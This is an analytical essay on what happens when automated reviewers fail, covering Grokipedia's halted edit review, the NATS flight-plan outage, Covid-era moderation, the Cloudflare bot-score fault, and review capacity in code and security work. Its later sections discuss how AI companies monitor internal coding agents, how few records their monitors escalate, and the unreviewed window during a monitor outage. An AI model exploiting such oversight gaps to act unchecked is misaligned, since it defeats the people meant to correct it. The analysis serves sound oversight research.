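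The two results are compatible because the studies measured time from different points. Geiger and Halfaker measured from the bad edit, so their figure includes the time before anyone noticed it. ClueBot NG helps mainly by shortening that period. Mindel and colleagues measured from when someone had found the problem, after which a bot that specialises in detection can do little to help. They also counted all the bots working on an article, whatever their function, while Geiger and Halfaker studied the loss of one very productive vandalism bot.

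The researchers used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates the factor by which each condition lengthens or shortens the time until a problem is over. The model can adjust for differences between articles that they measured, but nobody assigned bots to articles at random. If troubled articles attract both more bots and slower repairs, the comparison could hide a real benefit from the bots. This is less of a problem for the 2011 outages, because the bot stopped working on every article at once.

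The study also found that extra contributors sped up the cleanup less when fewer bots were editing the article, especially if those contributors were new to it. This may be because bots handle routine chores, which leaves newcomers free to deal with the actual problem. If so, a person who takes over during an outage may get less done than they did alongside the bot.

Cleanup took longer, however, when editors cited policies to justify their edits. Perhaps people cite policies mostly when they disagree, so the citations are a sign of a hard case rather than the cause of the delay. Either way, repairing an article often involves persuading other people, which a vandalism bot can't help with.

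### Grokipedia stops deciding

Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia on 27 October 2025 as a competitor to Wikipedia, with roughly 885,000 articles. It now lists over six million. xAI's language model, Grok, writes the articles. Readers can't edit them but can suggest changes through a form, and each suggestion appears as "in review" until Grok approves or rejects it.

For the first few months, Grokipedia reviewed suggested edits quickly. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism, a research centre at Columbia University, found that half of all suggestions received a decision within about three minutes. The decisions stopped around 24 April 2026. The halt had lasted more than three months when *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone* (DiResta and Robertson, 2026) described it on 5 August.

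The two researchers had noticed that some suggestions had been in review for over six weeks, and they wondered whether the model was avoiding sensitive topics. To find out, they suggested adding an uncontroversial fact to the article on SpaceX, which didn't mention that the company had recently sold shares to the public for the first time. Other users had suggested the same thing, some the day after the sale on 12 June, and all of these suggestions were still waiting.

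The researchers then looked at the most popular articles, reasoning that any edits still being reviewed would be there. Grokipedia doesn't publish a ranking, but its search box suggests the most-viewed titles that contain a given word. The researchers entered the 10,000 most common words in its titles and collected over 300,000 pages. Of these, 34,519 had suggested edits, 225,496 in total. None of these suggestions had received a decision in the previous three months. On the ChatGPT article, the model had approved 12 edits on 24 April, the day they were submitted, but every edit submitted later was still in review.

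It was also possible that only the visible queue had frozen and the model was still changing articles. The researchers compared archived copies of about 480 pages from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the body text. If those pages were a random sample, probably no more than about 0.6% of all pages had changed, though that could still be 36,000 of the six million articles. Archives also tend to copy popular pages more often, so the sample is weaker evidence about obscure ones.

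By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. New ones had arrived at an average of 216 a week since April, which accounts for only about 3,200 of them. If both figures cover the same pages, nearly 10,000 suggestions must have been waiting when the decisions stopped, or about one in 23 of all those made before the halt. The three-minute median did not reveal this backlog, because half of the suggestions can be answered within three minutes even if a few per cent are never answered. A median likewise reveals little about the vandalism that stands for months on Wikipedia.

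The number of suggestions also fell. People had made about 42% of the 225,496 suggestions, and xAI's own software had made the rest. The human share averages around 3,600 a week over the six months before the halt, compared with 216 a week afterwards. Some of the decline may have come before the halt, as interest in the launch faded. But people also have little reason to keep reporting errors when nothing happens, so a queue that is no longer processed can receive fewer reports than a working one and seem to need less attention.

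According to DiResta and Robertson, junk did not overwhelm the reviewer. In Grokipedia's records, 97% of all suggestions are labeled as updates of information, and the model had approved 76.5% of those updates before the halt. The label is weak evidence, because a biased or false edit could have it too, and the Tow Center found spam, vandalism and political manipulation among the suggestions. Still, if the model had kept approving suggestions at the same rate, it would have accepted about 9,600 of the 13,002 that were waiting. Most of those were probably real corrections to articles that people were still reading.

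The errors also spread beyond the site. Similarweb, a company that measures web traffic, estimates that Grokipedia had 6.7 million visits in June 2026. In March, an analysis by Ahrefs, which sells tools for search marketing, found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in AI systems' answers, most often in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had roughly 25 million citations. Someone with an error in their Grokipedia biography may find it repeated elsewhere, and they currently have no way to get it corrected at the source.

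### An edit log that changed afterwards

Outsiders can study Grokipedia's reviewer mainly through the log of suggestions and decisions attached to each article, but this log proved unreliable. When DiResta and Robertson compared it with the Tow Center's earlier copy, they found that many suggestions once listed as accepted were now listed as rejected.

The likely cause is a mass rewrite of the encyclopedia around 14 March. Each suggestion refers to a passage that the user highlighted. When the rewrite replaced those passages, the logging system could no longer find them, so it changed the old decisions to "rejected" and attached an error message about a missing passage. The article on the actress Prunella Scales had ten approved suggestions from the week of the launch. Nine now appear as rejected, although the article seems to include the suggested changes.

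An approval rate calculated from the current log would therefore be too low, and a user whose correction went in might conclude that the model had rejected it. The faulty entries also weaken some of the evidence about the halt, including the 76.5% approval rate, which the relabelling could have lowered. But the halt can be established without the labels, because the stalled suggestions were neither approved nor rejected, and archived copies of the articles independently show that the text had stopped changing.

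A public feed of edits across the whole site would have made the halt obvious to anyone watching, but it was already gone. An archived copy from 12 January shows the feed working, while one from 5 March shows an error page. Without the feed, someone had to collect tens of thousands of pages to establish that the halt had happened.

### Was the halt deliberate?

DiResta and Robertson write that someone "turned off" the system, but they could not establish that anyone did so on purpose. They don't know whether xAI is preparing a major revision of Grokipedia or has given up on it. One frequent contributor wrote that a person he took to be an xAI employee had acknowledged the problem but could not tell him its status. Musk had not posted about Grokipedia since February.

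The order of events gives some support to a deliberate wind-down. Two of xAI's own automated systems suggested edits alongside readers, and together they had made 57.8% of all suggestions. They stopped in stages between March and mid-April, before the decisions stopped. A sudden crash would more likely have stopped everything at once. But a series of faults after the March rewrite, or a gradual shift of staff or computers to other projects, could have produced the same sequence.

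xAI announced neither a fault nor a decision, so the reason made little difference to the people waiting. In the weeks after late April, users on Reddit and X began to comment that suggestions were piling up. In mid-June, the frequent contributor reported that the review system had been stuck for more than 50 days.

Users normally complain at once when a system fails closed, but this failure took longer to recognise because blocked suggestions on Grokipedia stayed "in review", just as they did when the reviewer was working but busy. More than half of all contributors had made only one suggestion, so most of them probably never came back to check. Users could have recognised the failure much sooner if the form had reported an error, or if suggestions had expired after a week with a message to the sender.

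### Willing people, with and without the power to act

When ClueBot NG stopped, Wikipedia failed open, meaning that new edits, good and bad, stayed on the page until a volunteer got to them. Grokipedia failed closed, since no suggestion could reach an article without the model's approval. Failing closed is usually more cautious, but that depends on what the reviewer blocks. The suggestions blocked on Grokipedia were mostly corrections, so existing errors stayed in the articles. Failing closed also kept out spam and political manipulation, which would have mattered more if a larger share of the suggestions had been malicious.

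The two sites differed even more in who could do the reviewer's job. Grokipedia had plenty of committed users, but they could only add suggestions to the queue, whereas on Wikipedia such users can revert a bad edit themselves. Thirteen people had made 42.6% of all the human suggestions on Grokipedia, nearly 40,000 between them, and the most active had submitted over 8,000 corrections across 4,000 pages.

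xAI could have let people decide, and the numbers were not out of reach. At five minutes per suggestion, which is a guess, the 13,002 waiting in August amount to about 1,080 hours of work, or a month for seven full-time reviewers. The 216 new ones each week would take one person about 18 hours. At the earlier rate of 3,600 a week, keeping up with the readers' suggestions would have taken seven or eight people permanently, and more if they also had to check the edits that xAI's own systems proposed.

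## What happened when automated checks or their human backup stopped in air traffic control, content moderation and web security?

Unlike Grokipedia, NATS, the company that runs air traffic control in most UK airspace, had trained staff with the authority to take over. When its flight plan software stopped on the morning of 28 August 2023, they began entering plans by hand straight away, but could enter only about 60 an hour. The software normally processed 700 to 800 in a busy hour, and about 900 at peak times.

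### One flight plan stops both systems

Airlines file a plan for each flight with Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation. Eurocontrol adds waypoints (named points along the route) and forwards the plan to the countries concerned. At NATS, software called FPRSA-R picks out the part of the route in UK airspace and passes it on for display to controllers. The software mainly translates plans, but it also rejects the few it can't handle, which staff correct by hand.

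The plan that stopped the system was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by an independent panel for the UK regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), reconstructs the sequence. The software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit point. It discarded two candidates because they were missing from the airline's original plan. The third was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan contained DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, so the software placed the flight's exit from UK airspace before its entry.

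FPRSA-R then disconnected itself, as its designers intended, to keep false data away from controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and disconnected itself too. Both stopped within about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply and data feed and was in a separate room, but it ran the same software. It could therefore replace a broken machine but not process a plan that had stopped the first system.

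The panel thought the software should have set this one plan aside and carried on. NATS objected that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected, and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, stressed that a lost plan could corrupt later updates to the same flight. In June 2024, about ten months after the failure and after the panel had finished its report, NATS found through tests that the 2018 version of the software would have done roughly what the panel wanted. A check in that version would have sent the plan to a person and let the software continue with the rest. The supplier left this check out when it rewrote the software in 2021, and NATS had never known it was there.

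### How four hours of stored data ran down

The software failed closed, which stopped flight data from reaching controllers but did not stop aircraft from taking off. A flight can normally depart once Eurocontrol has accepted its plan, so aircraft would have kept arriving in UK airspace without the information controllers needed. NATS therefore had to reduce the number of flights as well as enter plans by hand.

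NATS had some time to do this because a separate system stores flight data for the next four hours. In principle, controllers had data until 12:32. But stored plans go out of date as airlines change routes and departure times, and staff had to enter those changes by hand as well. They gave priority to aircraft already in the air. NATS told the panel that changes would overwhelm manual entry after about two hours, however much data the system had stored.

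Staff at Swanwick, the control centre in southern England where FPRSA-R runs, had seven terminals for this work. At 60 plans an hour, each terminal handled about one every seven minutes. The centre at Prestwick in Scotland also had terminals, but its staff were trained only to make minor edits. NATS asked Eurocontrol for restrictions at 10:43 and tightened them twice.

| In force from | Swanwick, flights per hour | Prestwick, flights per hour | Total |
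|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| 12:30 | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| 13:00 | 20 | 10 | 30 |

NATS writes in its final report that it based the first limit on the rate of manual entry, which is hard to reconcile with the panel's figure of 60 plans an hour. The likely explanation is that stored data still covered most flights at 11:00, so staff had to supply only part of what controllers needed. By 13:00 the stored data had run out and the limit was lower than 60, probably because staff were also entering data for flights that the restrictions could not stop.

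The exempt flights included aircraft already in the air and departures from outside Europe and its neighbouring regions. Staff also exempted 365 flights individually, after checking which aircraft were ready to leave and how much work controllers could take on. Traffic therefore consistently exceeded the declared limits.

### An immediate alarm and a slow repair

Engineers received an alarm as soon as FPRSA-R stopped, but they needed nearly four and a half hours to isolate the cause. They had set the messaging system to hold back new plans, so they believed that no data was reaching FPRSA-R. They therefore ruled out a single bad plan and looked for a more complex fault. But the faulty plan was already in a different queue, and each time the engineers reconnected FPRSA-R, the messaging system sent it the same plan and it stopped again.

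The engineer with more detailed knowledge of the system was on call at home because it was a public holiday. He first tried to help remotely. When that failed, he drove in, arriving about an hour and a half later. NATS contacted the system's supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, at 12:39, more than four hours after the failure. The supplier's engineers understood how the two systems interacted, and by 12:58 they had directed NATS to move the waiting messages into a separate queue.

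Automatic processing resumed at 14:27. According to a preliminary report by NATS (2023), the software then processed the next four hours of plans in about nine minutes. At 700 plans an hour, that would be 2,800 plans, which staff would have needed about 47 hours to enter by hand.

Airlines and airports learned of the problem much later than the engineers. Eurocontrol published the first restrictions at 10:45, more than two hours after the failure, and one group of regional airports found out from BBC News. Airlines told the panel that an earlier warning would have helped them prepare, even if the fault had turned out to be minor. NATS worried that such warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented.

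### What safety cost in capacity

NATS found no safety incidents resulting from the failure, but only 5,592 flights operated in UK airspace that day, against a forecast of 7,536. Some of the missing flights had gone around the UK. NATS's preliminary estimate was that airlines had probably cancelled more than 1,500. Another 575 were delayed, by nearly two hours on average.

The CAA estimated that cancellations affected about 300,000 passengers and that delays of over three hours affected another 95,000. At least 300,000 more had shorter delays. Some passengers did not get home until the end of the week, because planes and crews were in the wrong places and other flights were full.

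NATS lifted the last restriction at 18:03, but airlines had already cancelled many evening flights because they didn't know how long the outage would last. Air traffic control now had spare capacity that airlines could no longer use. At 20:30, Gatwick was expecting four arrivals an hour instead of around 20.

More staff could have entered more plans. NATS calculated that matching 80% of the software's capacity would take about 200 extra people, on a round-the-clock roster for the busiest seven months of the year. They would cost £10.75 million a year and, according to NATS, would make enough errors to create an unacceptable safety risk. The panel agreed that hiring them was not worthwhile. It put the total cost of the failure at roughly £75 million to £100 million, enough to pay for those staff for seven to nine years. On cost alone, hiring them would be worthwhile only if they prevented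 losses of this size at least once in that time. FPRSA-R had one such failure in its first five years, but one failure is too few to estimate reliably how often to expect another.

The panel instead asked NATS to look for ways to keep more flights moving with fewer restrictions. In December 2025, the CAA was still asking NATS for more evidence, according to its status report *Recommendations from the Independent Review of NERL's August 2023 Flight Planning System* (2025), although NATS had created a new post of Traffic Volume Manager. According to the same report, NATS's response to another incident, on 30 July 2025, avoided disruption like that of 2023. The CAA's *Addendum* (2026) lists the recommendation as one of the last two of 34 to be closed.

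### YouTube and Facebook lose their moderators

In March 2020, as Covid-19 spread, YouTube and Facebook sent moderators home. Many could not do the same work there, partly because it involved private data and distressing material. Until then, software had found much of the suspect content and people had made many of the decisions. The software kept running, but far fewer people were available to review what it escalated.

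YouTube could let the software remove videos without waiting for human review, which would wrongly remove more videos, or wait until someone had time to look, which would leave more harmful ones up. It mostly let the software remove them. It accepted the largest loss of accuracy in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where it considered missing a video especially harmful, and removals in those areas more than tripled.

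YouTube's enforcement reports show the overall effect. The company removed about 11.4 million videos between April and June 2020, up from 6.1 million between January and March. Uploaders appealed about 325,000 of the removals, roughly twice as many as in the earlier period. YouTube reinstated about 50% of the appealed videos, up from about 25%.

The reinstated videos were about 1.4% of all those removed, which is a minimum for the share of wrong removals because most uploaders never appeal. Half of the appealed videos were reinstated, but the share of mistakes among all removals was probably lower, since people who know they have broken a rule have less reason to appeal. The reports don't narrow the range between 1.4% and 50% any further, but they do show that known errors grew faster than removals.

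YouTube had prepared for this by assigning extra staff to appeals. It had also announced in March that it would generally not issue strikes, penalties that can lead to the loss of a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. Uploaders could therefore get wrongly removed videos back without a lasting penalty, but a video about current news might be of little use by then.

On Facebook and Instagram, some kinds of enforcement fell instead. Between the first and second quarters of 2020, action against posts about suicide and self-injury dropped from 1.7 million to 911,000 on Facebook, and from 1.3 million to 275,000 on Instagram. Action against child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram fell by about half, to 479,000 posts. In its enforcement report that August, Facebook, which also owned Instagram, attributed these declines to the shortage of reviewers.

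In these categories, people had judged difficult posts, and their decisions had also helped the software find identical or nearly identical copies. Without those decisions, the software had fewer confirmed examples to match, so it probably removed fewer posts automatically as well. By contrast, the number of hate speech posts Facebook acted on rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million after it had extended automatic detection to more languages.

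These counts don't measure the share of harmful posts that were caught, because the number of harmful posts may also have changed. Facebook normally estimates how common some kinds of content are from a sample of posts judged by people. That quarter it had too few reviewers to produce the estimates for nudity and graphic violence. It also often couldn't offer appeals, so the sharp fall in their number can't be used to judge how many removals were wrong. The shortage of reviewers reduced both the quality of moderation and Facebook's ability to measure it.

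The companies knew about the shortage from the first day because they had caused it. The public did not see figures on its effects until August. By September, YouTube was giving more decisions back to people, as its chief product officer, Neal Mohan, told the Financial Times.

### One faulty file at Cloudflare, two kinds of failure

Cloudflare runs a network that passes traffic between websites and their visitors and filters out attacks. Its Bot Management module uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a person rather than a program. Website owners decide how to use the scores, and many block requests that score low. No human team could take over the scoring, because each score is needed while the page is loading.

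The model depends on a file listing its features, the traits of a request that it uses to make a prediction. Cloudflare generated a new file every five minutes and sent it to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bots. On 18 November 2025, engineers changed the permissions on a database, and the query that built the file began to return duplicate entries. The module normally used about 60 features and could hold at most 200, a limit the new file exceeded. Cloudflare (2025) reports that the file doubled in size, although going from about 60 features to more than 200 would more than triple the number of features.

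Cloudflare was moving its customers to a new version of the proxy, the software that handles each request, and the file affected the two versions differently. In the new version, the error stopped the request and the visitor saw an error page. The old version kept handling requests but gave each one a score of zero, which rules that block low scores treat as a sure sign of a bot. Websites on the old version with such rules would have turned away large numbers of real people, while those that didn't use the score were unaffected.

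Visitors were shut out in both cases, but the old version's failure was harder to recognise because the website still received a score and acted on it as usual. The outcome depended on which score the software produced when it had no real result. If it had given every request a high score, the same fault would have let in every bot.

Cloudflare's timeline puts the first customer errors at 11:28 UTC, though another part of the same account puts the start of the failures at 11:20. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, and engineers started work a minute later. ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring company, also saw services begin to fail with server errors at about 11:30. Those errors were the new version's symptom, so someone who counted only server errors would have missed the zero scores.

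As at NATS, finding the cause took much longer than noticing the failure. Cloudflare was updating the database gradually, so each new file could be good or bad depending on which part of the database had produced it. The network repeatedly recovered and failed, which made engineers suspect an attack. Their suspicion grew when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, happened to go down at the same time. They were not confident that the Bot Management file was responsible until 13:37.

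People could not score the requests, but they could reroute some traffic. At 13:05, before they knew the cause, Cloudflare's engineers switched two internal services to an earlier version of the proxy. It had the same fault but did less damage because it handled the error differently. NATS's backup, by contrast, ran the same software as its main system and failed in the same way. At 14:24, Cloudflare's engineers stopped distributing new files, and by 14:30 they had replaced the bad one with an older copy. Most traffic then returned to normal, and the remaining services had recovered by 17:06.

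Website owners had fewer options, because most who weren't already logged in could not reach their settings. The login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's tool for checking that a visitor is human, which had also failed. An owner who realized the scores were wrong might therefore have been unable to switch off the rule that was blocking visitors. After the main repair, a backlog of login attempts overloaded the settings pages until about 15:30.

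Cloudflare didn't say how many people its zero scores turned away. It did report that its email filter temporarily lost access to one of its sources on sender reputation, a loss few customers would have noticed at the time. Mail still went through, but the filter detected spam less accurately, and some of its checks for newly registered domains did not run. Cloudflare reported no critical effect on customers.

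## How much of the work can people take over?

At NATS, staff could enter about 60 flight plans an hour by hand, roughly 8% of what the software normally processed. The share that people can take over depends on how many items arrive, how long each one takes and how many people are on duty. Organisations usually hire just enough people for the work the automated reviewer leaves to them, so staff can cover only a small part of its work when it stops.

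### A two-day outage in numbers

Suppose an automated reviewer receives 10,000 items a day, settles 97% of them, and escalates the other 300 to a team of five people. If each person reviews for six hours a day at five minutes an item, each can judge 72 items. The team can then judge 360 items a day, which is 60 more than it normally receives.

The reviewer then stops for two days, and every item has to wait for a person. The team judges 360 items a day, or 3.6% of those that arrive, and the other 9,640 join the backlog. After two days, 19,280 items are waiting.

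Once the reviewer is back, it escalates 300 new items a day as before, which leaves the team 60 judgements a day for the backlog. At that rate, clearing the backlog by hand takes about 321 days. If the restored reviewer screens the backlog first and escalates 3% of it, people need to judge about 578 items, and the team finishes in about ten days.

In general, if *N* items arrive each day, the reviewer escalates a share *e* of them, people can judge *H* a day and the outage lasts *d* days, then

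share covered during the outage = *H* / *N*

backlog = *d*(*N* − *H*)

days to clear it by hand = *d*(*N* − *H*) / (*H* − *eN*).

Screening the backlog first multiplies the last figure by *e*. The table shows how the results change with the size of the team.

| People on duty each day | Share covered | Backlog after two days | Days to clear by hand | Days to clear after screening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
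| 4 | 2.9% | 19,424 | Never | Never |
| 5 | 3.6% | 19,280 | 321 | 9.6 |
| 6 | 4.3% | 19,136 | 145 | 4.3 |
| 10 | 7.2% | 18,560 | 44 | 1.3 |

A sixth person barely changes how much the team can cover during the outage, but more than halves the recovery time, because spare capacity rises from 60 judgements a day to 132. If a team of five loses one person, the remaining four can judge only 288 items a day, so they fall behind by 12 a day even when the automated reviewer is working, and never catch up.

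Judging everything by hand would take 139 people. An organisation with ten times the items and ten times the staff would still cover only 3.6% of items during an outage. As with ClueBot NG, a better automated reviewer lowers that share. If it escalated only 1% of items and the organisation cut the team in proportion, people would cover 1.2%.

One assumption in the model is that waiting items keep their value. In practice, a user may have cancelled a request by the time someone reads it, which shortens the queue, or an agent may have submitted the same request several times, which lengthens it. Another assumption is that the system holds items back until someone has judged them. If the system fails open, the 19,280 items have already taken effect and the backlog is a list of things to audit. If one action in a thousand is harmful, the list would contain about 19 harmful actions. If the team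 worked through it by hand in random order, each harmful action would stay in effect for more than five months on average.

### Choosing which items to judge

When people can judge only 360 of 10,000 items a day, choosing the right items matters more than adding a few staff. If ten of the day's items are harmful and the team picks at random, it will see about one harmful item every three days. If someone could rank the items so that eight of the ten harmful ones were in the top 360, the team would see eight a day.

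When an automated reviewer fails, people may not be able to rely on its scores, the obvious way to rank items. A crashed reviewer produces no scores, and Cloudflare's old proxy gave every request the same score, which is just as useless for ranking. A reviewer that has begun to miss a class of harmful items would probably rank them near the bottom, so people who followed its ranking would be less likely to see them than if they picked items at random.

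Some programmers already depend on AI for this choice. In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 13% of developers said they used AI to decide which pull requests (proposed code changes) to look at, 25% to decide which changes deserved attention, and 79% to understand pull requests or guide their review. If the same model or provider supports all of these tools, an outage would remove the automated reviewer, the ranking and the explanations at once. People would then have more judgements to make, and each would take longer.

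A cruder ranking can use facts that don't come from the reviewer, such as whether an action deletes something, sends data outside the organisation or affects a live system. Suppose such a rule picks out 1,000 of the day's actions, including eight of the ten harmful ones. A team that judged a random 360 of those would see about three harmful actions a day, fewer than with the good ranking but eight times as many as with no ranking.

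Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, recommend sorting whole deployments by risk, so that an agent that checks loan applications gets more monitoring than one that summarises meetings. Staff can do this sorting before anything fails. They add that reviewing a bank's agent takes knowledge of the field, because the reviewer has to decide whether the agent's judgement was defensible or discriminatory. A bank therefore could not simply borrow people from another department to increase *H* for two days.

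### When code outgrew its reviewers

Reviewers can also fall behind without an outage. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the monthly average more than doubled, from 21.2 pull requests in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

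The total number of pull requests grew more, to 3.1 times its earlier level, because more developers were active. The number of people who reviewed them grew only 1.5 times. The company filled the gap mostly with automated reviewers. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The table converts the shares into numbers, starting from 100 pull requests in early 2025. It assumes that the higher human shares still applied then.

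| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by a person, with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Approved by a person without comment | 50 | 146 |
| Not reviewed by any person | 11 | 99 |
| Reviewed by AI (overlaps with the rows above) | 19 | 260 |

People commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, which is close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and have nothing to say, so silent approvals aren't all careless. But nearly all of the extra reviews ended without a comment, which careful reading would explain only if the code had unusually few faults.

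Waiting times also suggest that people did not get faster at careful review. He and colleagues measured the time from first commit (saved change) to merge that the slowest tenth of merged pull requests exceeded. This threshold climbed to about 66 hours in 2025 and fell again in early 2026. For pull requests on which a person had commented, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the surge. The overall figure improved because more changes were merged without a person commenting, some of them through a new system of automatic approval. In the model's terms, the company could not raise *H* fast enough, so it lowered *e*.

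People at this company could still take over much more than 3.6% of the work if the AI reviewers stopped. Since 84% of pull requests had an AI review and 32% had no human review, between 16% and 32% had only an AI review. To return to reviewing 89% of pull requests, people would have to review about 31% more than they do now. To return to commenting on 39%, they would have to comment on nearly twice as many as they do now. The first target seems feasible for a few days, but the second would be hard because reviewers already handle twice their former load.

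### What a flat revert rate can hide

Despite the lighter human review, He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers regard as essentially flat. The merge rate is a weak measure of quality, because a lenient reviewer lets more through. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change is a better measure, and it fell slightly.

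The researchers also checked whether developers had to repair AI-written changes soon after merging them. In the week after merging one, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging other changes. But they were also 4.8 points more likely to open a pull request for a new feature, which suggests that they were busier in general rather than busier with repairs.

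These results are good evidence against an obvious collapse, such as many changes that broke the product within days. They are much weaker evidence that the automated reviewers catch what people used to catch. As on Wikipedia, people don't revert a change if they haven't noticed its fault, and developers who do notice may write a fix instead.

The revert rate can even stay flat while quality falls. Suppose that 2% of changes used to have a serious fault, and developers found and reverted half of those. If 4% have one now and developers find and revert only a quarter, the revert rate is still 1%, but the share of changes with an undiscovered fault has risen from 1% to 3%. Nothing in the study shows that this happened, but it is a reasonable worry, because people who examine less of the code have fewer chances to notice faults.

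A constant share also hides growth in the total. If the company merges three times as many changes and the same share are faulty, it has three times as many faulty changes. If each takes as long to correct as before, the exposure also triples.

The study covers one company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and developers were not randomly assigned to use them. The evidence from public code is less dramatic. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, a rate that had hardly changed since early 2024. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few very active contributors probably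 account for it. Among contributors the paper classes as "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% to below 30%. They already got less review than others before coding agents were in use, so AI can explain only part of the difference.

### Alerts in security operations centres

A security operations centre is a team that watches an organisation's computers for attacks. Its software raises alerts, and analysts decide which matter. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues measured the workload at the centre that protects the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois. Its nine members protected more than 17,000 users. Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitoring raised 24,965 alerts a day. An automatic system handled 44.9% of them, mostly by blocking the sender, which left about 13,764 a day for people.

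If all nine had spent eight hours every day on alerts alone, they would have had 19 seconds for each one. They can't have investigated every alert separately, but they didn't need to, because one attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021, an attacker broke into a server through a database account that had no password, then used the server to scan and attack other machines. It set off about 1,100 alerts in three and a half hours before an analyst noticed and cut it off. These were nearly all of the 1,114 alerts that Yang and colleagues linked to successful attacks in those 20 months. One judgement was enough for all the alerts from that attack, so a count of alerts can greatly overstate the work.

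The alerts began at 3:44 in the morning, and the analyst responded at 7:11. More of the centre's attacks started outside working hours than within them, but staff discovered most attacks during working hours, with a peak between 8 and 10 a.m. The centre is open day and night but has fewer people on duty at night. Capacity in an outage depends on how many people are on duty at that hour, which a daily average does not show. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025) reports that 79% of such centres operate around the clock and that the most common size is two to ten people. Five employees who each work 40 hours a week provide, on average, 1.2 people on duty at any time. The worked example needs five people present every day, which in practice means employing at least seven.

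Investigating a real attack also takes far longer than five minutes. At the Illinois centre, 65% of the attacks with a record of who investigated them needed two or more analysts, and investigations took 53 days on average in the 28 cases with usable dates. If one such case took a person away from the team of five, the remaining four would never catch up, as the table shows.

Even routine judgements can take longer than the example assumes. *SherAgent* (2026) describes a system that helps analysts trace attacks and reports a user study in which people needed 10 to 20 minutes for each high-severity alert. At that pace, 300 escalations a day would take 50 to 100 hours. If each person reviewed for six hours a day, a team would need nine to 17 people just to keep up while the automated reviewer was working.

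Alert volumes differ so much between security centres that no single figure is typical. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI in security work, cites reports of a few hundred to well over ten thousand alerts a day, and puts the median organisation at roughly 100. Part of the spread probably comes from counting alerts at different stages, since a centre may have thousands of raw alerts but only hundreds after filtering.

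There is less research on how many alerts go unread. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) defines an "uninvestigated rate", the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision. In the worked example, this rate would be 96.4% during the outage. The paper's evidence that backlogs are growing in real centres comes from industry reports. Figures like the one in Dark Reading's *SOC Teams*, that 62% of alerts "ultimately just get ignored", are widely quoted. The 62% comes from a survey by Vectra, which sells detection tools and has an interest in a high number. It reflects what respondents believed, not a count from their records.

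A count from records could also mislead. Ndichu and colleagues describe how overloaded analysts write rules that suppress whole groups of alerts, skim by severity, or rely on a tool's score. An alert closed by a rule may look settled in the records even though no person saw it.

### Who reviews the alerts at AI companies?

GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes people in much the same position at AI companies, who judge what monitors flag in the work of internal agents. At OpenAI, these reviewers belong to the Safety Oversight and Security Incident Response teams, according to LLMBase. None of the sources cited here gives the number of people doing this work at OpenAI or any other AI company, though a figure may exist elsewhere.

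AiNews reports that OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of records of coding agents at work in about five months, and that roughly 1,000 conversations went to people. That is about seven a day. Many came from OpenAI staff who were deliberately testing the monitor. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, the monitor read more than 130,000 records a day and escalated at most one in 20,000.

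If OpenAI had only enough reviewers for those escalations, with the same spare capacity as the team in the example, those reviewers could cover about 0.006% of the records by hand. The true share could be much higher, because these teams have other duties and OpenAI could reassign people in an emergency. But even with a hundred times the capacity, they would cover less than 1%.

OpenAI's agents could keep working if the monitor stopped, because it reviews their work afterwards, normally within 30 minutes. Once restored, the monitor could go through the accumulated records and pass the usual tiny fraction to people, who would have only about seven more conversations to review for each day of the outage. Any harm the agents did in the meantime would go unaddressed until the monitor reached the record of it.

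## How many errors do people catch when the decision returns to them?

People who take over from an automated reviewer will also miss some of the harmful items they review. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, only 143 refused the dangerous command (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). On these cases, returning to manual approval would increase the misses from 116 to 910, nearly eight times as many.

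### What the testers and the classifier missed

Anthropic also counted the cases where only the tester or only the classifier stopped the command. The other numbers in the table come from subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

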